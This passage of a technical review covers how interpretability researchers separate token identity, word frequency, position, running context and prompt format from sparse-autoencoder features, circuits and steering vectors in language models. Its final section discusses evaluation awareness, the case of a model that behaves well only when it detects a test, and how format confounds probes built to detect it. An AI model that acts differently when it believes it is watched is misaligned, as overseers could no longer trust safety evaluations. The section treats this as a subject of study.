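One can also keep the token information in the features and label it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, train an SAE whose feature directions stay close to the vectors that the language model itself uses for its input tokens. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_v$ the input vector of token $v$, they find the closest token,

$$s_i=\max_v \cos(d_i,w_v),$$

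and add $-\lambda_{\text{anchor}}$ times the average of $s_i$ to the loss. After training, each feature takes the name of its closest token.

In every layer of GPT-2 small except the last, 89 to 94% of the features had a similarity of at least 0.8 to some token. In an ordinary SAE, no feature reached 0.8, and most had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Both SAEs explained 96.5% of the variance in the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked well in the first layer, with 92.8% of features above the cutoff, but not in the last.

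It is surprising that so many features can move onto token directions without worsening the reconstruction. Part of the reason may be that the dictionary is very large, with one feature per vocabulary token, while only 32 can be active at a time. The 89 to 94% figure includes every feature in the dictionary, even those that are rarely active and can point anywhere without affecting the reconstruction. Weighting the count by how often each feature is active would make it more informative.

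Zhang and colleagues also tried fixing the features to be exactly the token vectors, but the reconstructions of GPT-2's activations were worse than a constant guess. So a small number of token vectors can't rebuild the activations, and it matters that the features can deviate from those vectors.

A token name also doesn't show what a feature does. Zhang and colleagues warn that it "is not a feature explanation", only a place to start looking. A feature named "court" might respond to the word, to legal text in general, or to something else with a nearby direction.

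A feature's direction seems to match its behaviour better when the feature responds to a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.674 between such a feature's direction and its token's input vector, compared with 0.392 for features that respond to several unrelated things. The similarity falls in deeper layers, so a table of input vectors would be a poor bias model for the later part of a network. This supports Dooms and Wilhelm's choice to record each token's activations at the layer they study.

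### Where the model keeps word frequency

A token table also removes some effects of frequency, because each token's vector includes any constant effect of that token being rare or common. But a language model also has to account for how common the possible next tokens are, and the current token's vector doesn't capture how this changes with context.

In some models, part of the frequency information is easy to locate. GPT-2 adds the same learned vector to its activations just before turning them into predictions, whatever the text. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this vector and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In the smallest GPT-2, it rose from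 0.14 to 0.83 because, without the vector, the model gave rare words too much probability and common words too little.

A constant vector of this kind is close to a ready-made bias model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on machine learning abstracts, the vector came to match word frequencies in the abstracts more closely. In BERT, the activations just before this step were almost at right angles to the vector, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so they contained little of the same frequency signal. They did contain some, since random directions in a space of that size would average about 0.03.

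The vector matters much less in bigger models. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, removing it raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest version, but from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest. The larger models still matched word frequencies without the vector, so they must do most of this matching in other parts of the model. Subtracting the vector from a large model therefore does not remove the effect of frequency.

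Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found some of the other places. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and computed a frequency direction $v$ from the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average over all tokens. They then held each neuron in the last layer at its average value and measured how the model's loss changed. To find out how much of the change involved frequency, they restored the frequency part of the logits and measured again. If $l$ are the original logits and $l'$ those after the intervention, the restored logits are

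$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{(l-l')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

For a few neurons, much of the effect on the loss disappeared. Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons, and they found similar ones in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

The neurons help regulate the model's confidence. When the model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the overall word frequencies, which are a sensible default. One neuron in Pythia 410M moves predictions in that direction by suppressing common words. This works because the model, on average, gives common words even more probability than their frequency justifies.

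Removing frequency is therefore a poor choice if the aim is to understand how the model makes predictions, because subtracting the frequency direction would also remove part of how the model hedges its predictions when uncertainty is high. Frequency could still be a nuisance for someone interpreting a feature that is supposed to represent medical expertise.

### A next-word table inside the network

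Token identity also helps with prediction, since the current word alone is often a good guide to the next one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a language model that acts as a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one only. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask that sets most of them to zero, using a penalty to keep the number of remaining weights small, so that those weights imitate a bigram model.

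About 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions in models of up to a billion weights, not counting the input and output vectors, which were left intact. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights produced surprisals (measures of how unlikely each next token is) that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The subnetwork's weights were concentrated in the first MLP block.

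A search over so many weights could find a subnetwork that imitates bigrams even if the model never uses it that way. Chang and Bergen did find subnetworks that imitated bigrams, though less well, in models with random weights, especially when they supplied trained input and output vectors. But removing the subnetwork from a trained model ruined the model's predictions, and the model then repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. The trained model clearly depends on the subnetwork's weights, though perhaps not only for bigrams. Subnetworks of a given size matched bigrams less well late in training than earlier, and Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had started to reuse some of the weights for more complex predictions.

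The first layer also changes what the activations represent. In GPT-2 large, Chang and Bergen estimated how far they would have to rotate each layer's activations to match the final ones, which the model uses to predict the next token. The typical angle fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees in the first layer, while the angle to the current token's input vector rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this shift. By layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm trained most of their SAEs, the table entry for a token probably contains both the token's identity and a guess about the next token.

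ChromBPNet's users can detach the bias model and study what remains, but a language model without its bigram subnetwork works too poorly to study. Chang and Bergen propose starting with the bigram subnetwork alone, adding the components of a suspected circuit, and seeing how the predictions change. The bigram subnetwork stays in place, as the frozen bias model does during ChromBPNet's training, so researchers attribute to the circuit only the changes it makes to the bigram predictions.

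## Can position and running context be split off?

Position is easier to isolate than token identity, because a researcher can put almost any text at any position. Averaging over many texts cancels most of the differences between them and leaves the effect of position. Running context, the information the model has accumulated from the text so far, is harder to isolate because it differs between texts and changes from token to token.

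### Averaging over texts

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the activations at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, $\text{pos}_t$, is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part, $\text{ctx}_c$, is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder.

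Suppose one of the numbers in the activations is 4 early in a contract and 8 late in it, and 2 and 6 at the same positions in a recipe. The overall average is 5. The average is 3 at the early position and 7 at the late one, so position contributes −2 early and +2 late. The average is 6 for the contract and 4 for the recipe, so the contract contributes +1 and the recipe −1. The overall average and these contributions add up exactly to each original number. For example, the early number in the contract is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4.

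Song and Zhong applied this to 6,400 samples of text. In GPT-2, the position parts formed a smooth curve that took up about 11 of the 768 dimensions, and they were almost at right angles to the context parts, with an average cosine of 0.05. The context parts reflected subject matter, with an average similarity of 0.44 within a document and 0.10 between documents.

Position and context separated less cleanly in Llama 2. By the paper's measure, position's relative size fell from 0.84 in GPT-2 to 0.14 on the same kind of web text. The average cosine between position and context rose to 0.19, and was 0.32 on Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to its input, while Llama 2 uses position only when attention compares tokens, so a weaker position part is not surprising.

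The split can also help explain a circuit. An attention head scores pairs of tokens, and Song and Zhong divided these scores into position terms and terms for everything else. The position terms dominated in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the other terms dominated in heads that find an earlier copy of the current token, as in the "Mrs Dalloway" circuit. The heads that find copies therefore seem to match tokens rather than rely on memorised distances.

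### What the average contains and what it misses

If the texts start at random places in their documents, content has no systematic relation to position, so its contribution to the average shrinks by the square root of the number of texts, or about 80-fold for 6,400 texts. But if every text starts at the beginning of its document, titles and greetings will be common at the first few positions, and the position part will include them no matter how many texts one averages.

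Feeding the model random tokens avoids this problem, much as using naked DNA avoids transcription factors. Song and Zhong tried it with BLOOM, another language model, and the position parts still formed a smooth curve in about 10 dimensions, but they compared the curve's general shape, not the vectors themselves. A model may process nonsense differently from real text, so position parts from random tokens could be wrong for ordinary writing.

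Averaging also assumes that position has the same effect in every text. Suppose the number still rises from 4 to 8 in the contract but stays at 2 throughout the recipe. The position parts are now −1 and +1. Subtracting them from the recipe's values gives 3 early and 1 late, a decline that wasn't in the original values. The remainder term corrects this, but anyone who uses the position part alone will misread both texts.

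Real models have position signals that such an average can't capture. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Token 200 may end a sentence in one text and start a paragraph in another, so the average loses this distance. It also misses the character count within a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to place line breaks. These signals end up in the remainder, along with information about individual tokens. Song and Zhong call the remainder "not negligible" but did not study it in detail.

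### Giving position its own dimensions

One can also skip the averaging and look for the dimensions that hold position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a layer's activations into blocks of dimensions and interprets each block. In one layer, one 32-dimension block held position and another held longer-range context, such as the topic. Two other blocks had no clear meaning, and in another layer one block seemed to mix repetition with the current token.

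Newer designs build the separation into the model. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a model with separate streams for meaning, absolute position and relative position. The model predicts missing words from the meaning stream only. The absolute-position stream shrank to two dimensions, which captured the structure of the document, so discarding that stream would remove this structural information along with the token count.

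*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's content into a short vector and supplies position to the attention separately. Probes found little position information in the content vector, even though its input contains some from earlier layers. The paper concludes that the model learned to keep content and position separate, but compression alone could account for some of the missing position information. The probes were also much less accurate at recovering token identity from the content vector than from the full activations, which have four times as many dimensions.

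### Predicting an activation from earlier ones

Song and Zhong's context part is an average over the whole text, including tokens the model hasn't reached yet. Subtracting it from the tenth token would remove information that the model didn't have at that point. Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose in *Priors in Time*, uses only earlier tokens. It divides each activation $x_t$ into a predictable part and a novel part:

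$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

The columns of $D$ are feature directions. An attention layer computes the predictable strengths $z_{p,t}$ by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and mixing those that match. The method scales this mixture to fit $x_t$ as closely as possible and subtracts the result from $x_t$. A standard SAE then encodes what is left as a few novel features, $z_{n,t}$. All the parts train together, and the sparsity limit applies only to the novel part.

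The method builds on a finding by Lubana and colleagues that 500 earlier tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. That figure measures fit rather than prediction, because they chose the mixture of earlier activations to match the current one. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 22%. The attention layer also uses the current activation to set the mixture, so "predictable" here means that an activation can be expressed in terms of earlier ones.

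On web text, the method's reconstructions explained 79% of the variance in activations, matching the best standard SAE. The two parts behaved very differently.

| | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's size, web text | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Variance explained on its own, web text | 17% | 66% |
| Similarity to slowly changing activations, stories | 0.75 | 0.19 |
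| Similarity to quickly changing activations, stories | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Effective number of directions used | 20–30 | 390–410 |

Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for similarity to the slow part of the activations and 0.54 for the fast part, so they capture some of the running context but more of what changes at each token. The predictable part makes up 80% of the activations' size but explains only 17% of their variance. Lubana and colleagues note that the 80% agrees with the earlier 80% figure, but that figure was a share of variance, not size. Something that barely changed from token to token could also be large and explain little variance.

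### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

To test whether the predictable part follows the meaning of a text, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. The novel part and the standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case. But tokens from the same event tend to be closer together, so any slowly changing signal would do fairly well on this test. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would show how much the events themselves matter.

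They also used 50 garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Each sentence had an unambiguous counterpart, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the subject, verb and object phrases were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable part, but changed a lot for the novel part and for standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct structure. But the model processes "man" before "the boat", so its activations at "man" can't yet reflect how the ambiguity is resolved. A signal that was insensitive to individual words would give the same result.

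The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations. Only the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also traced a much smoother path through each conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much the path twists, compared with 25 to 30 for the alternatives. Tokens ran from early to late along this path. The predictable part therefore contains position as well as context, and the method doesn't separate the two.

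Lubana and colleagues also found some causal evidence. They gave the model random walks on a grid of nine words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They then replaced the predictable part at the last token with the one from another word. For four of the nine words, the model's next-word predictions changed as the grid implied. For two of those four, changing the novel part also affected the predictions.

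ChromBPNet discards the predictable component, but here that component contains the topic, the speaker and the current event, so a researcher interested in meaning would want to keep it. The novel part is still useful for finding features tied to particular words, and its features for subjects such as universities and slang look much like those of an ordinary SAE.

Because both parts train at the same time, the training objective alone doesn't determine how the signal is divided between them. In some runs, especially on Llama models, the novel part suddenly began doing all the reconstruction, and the predictable part contributed nothing. A different sparsity rule fixed this. Lubana and colleagues suggest a more principled solution, in which the predictable part must reconstruct the activations by itself and the novel part reconstructs only what is left. That would be closer to ChromBPNet's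 staged training.

### Rewarding features that persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the activations whole and divide the features instead. They set aside 20% of an SAE's features as high-level features, which have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves. The other 80% fill in the rest. An extra loss rewards high-level features for staying similar from one token to the next. In one direction, for text $i$ in a batch, it is

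$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{i},\,z_{t-1}^{i})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{i},\,z_{t-1}^{j})}},$$

where $z$ holds the high-level feature strengths and $s$ is cosine similarity. The sum over other texts $j$ stops the features from becoming constant. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts gives a loss of 0.37. Constant features would have a similarity of 1 in both cases and a loss of 0.69.

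Bhalla and colleagues used probes on exam questions to test whether the features captured three kinds of information: the question's subject (semantic), which question a token came from (contextual), and the token's part of speech (syntactic). Temporal SAEs did clearly better than standard SAEs on the first two and about as well on the third. Reconstruction was nearly unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard types.

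They also varied the design in Pythia 160M, using probes on five features. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the design | Semantic | Contextual | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple similarity penalty, with no comparison between texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Compare with a random earlier token | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |

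The last two rows show a trade-off between context and syntax. The researcher partly determines what the SAE finds by choosing what should persist and how many features to reserve for it. The separation is also incomplete. The high-level features hold most of the semantic information, but both groups hold syntactic information because the high-level features must reconstruct the activations on their own.

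Features that persist across an answer's tokens can also reflect nuisance variables, because an answer's length and style can persist just as its topic does. Bhalla and colleagues compared answers that people had chosen or rejected in a safety dataset, and found that several high-level features, including one for "legal and formal language", were more active in the rejected answers. These features turned out to track length, as rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

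### A timescale for each feature

Reserving 20% of the features for slow information is arbitrary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn how long to persist. Feature $j$ has a state $h_j$, which combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_{j,t}=(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}+\lambda_j\,h_{j,t-1}.$$

The SAE reconstructs the language model's activations from these states. If carrying a feature's state forward helps reconstruct activations at later tokens, training raises $\lambda_j$. The median $\lambda_j$ in Pythia 160M was about 0.13, so a typical feature kept about 13% of its state from one token to the next. Features' states tended to decay more slowly in larger models, with a median $\lambda_j$ of 0.34 in Pythia 12B.

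Luo and colleagues first checked that ordinary SAE features reflect lasting context. After a feature became active, the activations stayed closer to its direction for much longer in real documents than in text made of sentences from different documents. But adding a standard SAE's features from the previous token reduced its reconstruction error by less than 1%. The current activation already contains most of the useful context, even if a standard SAE doesn't describe it well.

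To find out what the slow features represent, they joined exam questions from five subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Features | 1% of features | All features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| Same features averaged over time, $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25% |
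| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 1% of features contain nearly all the subject information that the whole Persistent SAE does, and finding them required no subject labels. But the probe predicted the subject even better when Luo and colleagues gave it all the standard features, averaged over time. Neighbouring tokens usually have the same subject, so averaging helps with any features. The advantage of Persistent SAEs is that they concentrate this information in a few features without losing reconstruction quality.

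One of the slow features in Gemma, for cosmology, has a $\lambda$ of 0.92, so its state still halves about every eight tokens unless the feature becomes active again. A feature like this can follow a topic over hundreds of tokens only if the language model's own activations keep reactivating it. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the remembered state and this reactivation contribute.

In their comparison, Temporal Feature Analysis had over a billion more parameters than Persistent SAEs but explained less of the variance in Gemma 2 2B (62% versus 73%). They trained Temporal Feature Analysis on about 500 million tokens, while Lubana and colleagues used a billion and reported 79% on web text. The ranking might therefore change with longer training.

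### When both parts use the same direction

Temporal Feature Analysis forces the novel part to be orthogonal to the predictable part, at least before the SAE encodes it. Lubana and colleagues found that the two reconstructed parts were also almost orthogonal, but this mostly confirms that the constraint works. It doesn't show that the language model separates old and new information.

The constraint causes errors when context and the current word push the activations in the same direction. Suppose one direction represents law and another represents sport, and the word "court" always adds 0.6 to law and 0.8 to sport. In a legal judgment, the context contributes 1 to law, so the activations are (1.6, 0.8). If the method correctly identifies the context's direction as law, it scales the predictable part to (1.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8) as novel. It therefore attributes the word's legal meaning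 to the context, and the novel part of "court" in a judgment appears to be about sport.

In a tennis report, where the context contributes 1 to sport, the activations are (0.6, 1.8) and the novel part is (0.6, 0). The same word now appears to be about law, although its contribution has not changed. An SAE trained on the novel parts would therefore need two unrelated features to represent it. If a word's contribution instead opposed the context's, the method would shrink the predictable part, and the context would look weaker than it was.

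This is acceptable if "novel" just means whatever the past can't express, but misleading if someone reads the novel part as what the current word contributed. Removing position has the same problem. In GPT-2, position takes up about 11 of 768 dimensions, so deleting them would remove only about 1.4% of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector. But in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where the average cosine is 0.32, deleting even one position direction would remove about 10% of the squared length of a typical context vector. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) also cites a proof by Gu and colleagues that standard position vectors are not at right angles to word vectors, so no choice of dimensions can separate them completely.

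ChromBPNet's bias and residual models can learn different effects from the same DNA letters, as they did for CA repeats, so they don't need to be orthogonal. A rule that barred the residual model from using any pattern in the bias model would have hidden the dip in accessibility at those repeats. ChromBPNet can allow this overlap because its bias model learns from separate data, but there is no such data for running context.

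## Can formatting and style be removed before features and circuits are read?

Formatting is easier to vary than running context, because a researcher can write the same question as a casual message or as a multiple-choice item. The researcher can therefore estimate the effects of format and style on text that lacks the property of interest, then remove them, much as ChromBPNet learns Tn5's preferences from closed chromatin. Another option is to compare two texts that share a format, so that its effects cancel without being modeled.

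### Emotion vectors and neutral text

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used neutral text to clean up emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

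That subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being fiction. It can't remove a style that goes with one emotion. If angry characters tend to speak informally, the anger vector will also contain informality. The researchers did find that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the vectors. They therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which those activations varied most, and kept enough of them to account for 50% of the variance. If these directions are $u_1,\dots,u_K$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

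$$v' = v-\sum_{k}(v\cdot u_k)\,u_k.$$

Suppose one of the directions measures formality, and the anger vector is (−0.6, 0.8), with formality as the first number. The cleaned vector is (0, 0.8), so a text's formality no longer affects its anger score.

The neutral transcripts have the same role as background regions, and the 50% cutoff is about as arbitrary as ChromBPNet's limit on reads. But unlike ChromBPNet's correction, this projection deletes an entire direction. The −0.6 component it removes accounts for 36% of the vector's squared length, and that component is part of the concept if the model represents anger partly as informality. We can't tell from neutral text alone whether the model does this.

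The projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the qualitative findings were the same without it. This is reassuring about the findings, but it also means they provide little evidence that the projection removed anything important. Sofroniew and colleagues say some confounds probably remain. *Gemotions*, which repeats the procedure on a Gemma 4 model, describes the removed part as "syntax, topic, style". That is a plausible guess, but the procedure selects directions by how much activations vary along them, regardless of what they represent.

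### Removing the language a text is written in

In multilingual search, the nuisance signal can be language. A search system typically turns each query and each passage into one vector, called an embedding, and ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The embeddings encode language as well as meaning, so the system tends to return Chinese passages for a Chinese query even when passages in other languages are more relevant.

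In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on these embeddings, with 262,144 features, at most 4,096 of them active at a time. They measured how often each feature was active in texts from each of ten languages, and selected those active in at least 99.9% of the texts in at least one language. A feature for a topic would rarely be active that often. Before each search, they set the selected features to zero in both queries and passages and rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining features.

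They tested this on two collections in which every passage has a translation in every language, so they knew which passages should match a query equally well. The table gives nDCG@20, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first 20 results.

| Embeddings | Belebele, 10 languages | XQuAD, 6 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
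| Main directions of variation removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Rebuilt by the SAE, nothing removed | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Selected features removed | 0.653 | 0.861 |

The method in the second row is similar to the neutral-text projection, except that it removes the main directions of the embeddings themselves. It barely helped, so the improvement came from choosing features by their relation to language. For Chinese queries on Belebele, the top 20 results contained an average of 17.4 irrelevant passages before the edit, 17.0 of them in Chinese. After the edit, they contained 13.2, of which 5.3 were in Chinese.

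It is less clear that the removed features represent language identity. When Kim and colleagues removed only the features specific to a single language, the Belebele score fell to 0.518, below the original. The gain appeared only when they also removed features that were nearly always active in two or more languages. Such features could still carry language information if they activate more strongly in some languages than in others, but they could also represent something else that makes passages in the same language look alike.

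The method was also sensitive to the cutoff. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.5% reduced the Belebele score to 0.087, because the edit then removed much of the meaning too. On a second embedding model, the method raised the Belebele score only from 0.540 to 0.543. The XQuAD score rose from 0.741 to 0.756, but rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything had already raised it to 0.753.

### Matched prompts and logit differences

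The cancelling strategy doesn't need an estimate of the nuisance. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used it to find the attention heads that let a model continue a pattern, such as giving antonyms. A clean prompt contains pairs such as "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small" and ends with "Clean →". A corrupted prompt has the same layout and last word, but its pairs, such as "House → Cold", follow no rule.

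They used activation patching, running the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from clean prompts, and measuring how much the probability of "Dirty" rose. A head that responds only to arrows and line breaks produces the same output on clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing its output has no effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues used matched prompts to check their emotion vectors. In one template, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the number of milligrams varies from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The vectors' activity changed with the dose. Style can't explain this, because the rest of the wording stayed the same.

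A researcher can also cancel effects within a single prompt by comparing two possible answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, define the logit difference as

$$m=\operatorname{logit}(y_+)-\operatorname{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer of interest and $y_-$ is the alternative. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels.

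Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a logit of 6 and "Rome" a logit of 2. All other tokens together count as much as one token with a logit of 7, so "Paris" has a probability of 27%. Now suppose putting the same sentence in a geography quiz adds 3 to the logit of every city. The probability of "Paris" rises to 87%, although the model has no more information about France and the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is still 4.

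The cancellation fails if the nuisance affects the two answers differently, as frequency often does. Suppose the answers are "Paris" and "Vaduz" (the capital of Liechtenstein), each is one token, and "Paris" is 1,000 times as common. A component that adds 0.2 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit shifts the logit difference towards "Paris" by $0.2\ln 1000\approx 1.4$. Someone using the logit difference to find the circuit for capitals would include this component, though it responds only to frequency.

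Adding matched prompts can fix this. If the researcher also measures the logit difference for "The capital of Liechtenstein is" and subtracts one result from the other, the 1.4 cancels, provided the frequency effect is equally strong in both prompts. It may not be, because Stolfo and colleagues found that token frequency neurons help move predictions towards word frequencies when a model is uncertain. If the model is less certain about Liechtenstein and the factor there is 0.4, the frequency effect is 2.8, and the subtraction leaves a frequency effect of −1.4.

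Subtracting one fragment end's signal from the other's in MNase-seq also assumes that one contribution is equal in both measurements. In that case, though, the shared contribution was the biology, so the subtraction removed the biology and left the bias.

Another way to cancel a nuisance effect is to swap the answers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and compared the logits of the two letters. They tested every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons. Each activity in a pair is labelled A once and B once, so a fixed preference for the letter A cancels out.

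### Steering vectors that learned the answer format

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. The two sets should differ only in the behaviour, but *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, so the vector may encode those differences instead.

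Tan and colleagues looked for this problem in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's traits and behaviour. They computed each vector by averaging the differences between the activations at the two answer letters, and randomised which letter stood for the behaviour. About half the differences are then "A minus B" and the rest "B minus A", so the effect of the letters should cancel in the average. They added each vector at several strengths and measured how well it steered by the slope of the logit difference.

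For several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The slope also depended on which letter stood for the behaviour, despite the balancing. Vectors for a dataset on accepting correction worked better when it was B, while those for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when it was A. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

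Balancing can't remove an effect like this because the effect isn't simply additive. Suppose steering at strength $\lambda$ gives a logit difference of $2\lambda+1$ when A stands for the behaviour and $0.5\lambda-1$ when B does. Averaging the two cancels the fixed preference for A and gives $1.25\lambda$. But the vector is still four times as effective when A stands for the behaviour as when B does, and the average doesn't show this.

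Opiełka and colleagues found an even clearer case of a steering vector carrying format. They summed the average outputs of the attention heads selected by activation patching to get a function vector. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from ordinary English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from multiple-choice antonym prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with brackets.

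The matched prompts cancelled out the effect of format when the heads were selected, but that effect was not subtracted from the heads' outputs. Subtracting the same heads' average outputs on corrupted multiple-choice prompts might remove the bracket, since those prompts have the same layout.

Opiełka and colleagues instead looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. Patching had selected hardly any of these heads, and in each of four models the two lists' top five heads did not overlap. Patching between formats still identified the original heads. The format-independent vectors also had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept.

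Removing everything that depends on format could leave a good representation of "antonym" but discard the attention heads that contribute most to the answer.

Results from one format may also not carry over to another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested whether steering worked in free text as it had in multiple choice. It did for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But for hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

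### Detecting a test or detecting a quiz

Format has also misled researchers who study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Safety evaluations would be useless for a model that behaves well only during tests. To look for this ability, researchers often train a probe on the activations to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. But benchmark questions also tend to have lettered options and a fixed layout, so the probe may be detecting format instead.

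In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two by using a language model to rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions that don't mention a test. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B labelled each kind of prompt as evaluation.

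| The probe trained on | Benchmark questions | MuTual opening lines | User prompts | User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual kind of probe, in the first row, had mostly learned to recognise the layout. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of its training prompts. Formality doesn't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the user prompts as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone but kept their free form.

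Devbunova concludes that training on all four kinds lets the probe learn the real difference between evaluation and ordinary use. The new probe clearly relies less on layout, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. All the ordinary-use prompts, rewritten or not, came from a single collection. The probe labelled all the dialogue opening lines it was given as evaluation, though such lines give little sign that anyone is testing the model. It also labelled none of the prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, though researchers wrote them to test models.

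Closely matched prompts don't fully solve the problem either. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. Pairing each evaluation announcement with each ordinary-use one and subtracting their average activations gave 36 directions per model. Two directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions built from different pairs.

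The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models show more evaluation awareness. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between model size and the usual score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the 36 directions and negative for 15.

Matching cancels what two prompts share, but any difference in wording remains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's results weaken this argument, since the words that signal a test can determine much of the direction.

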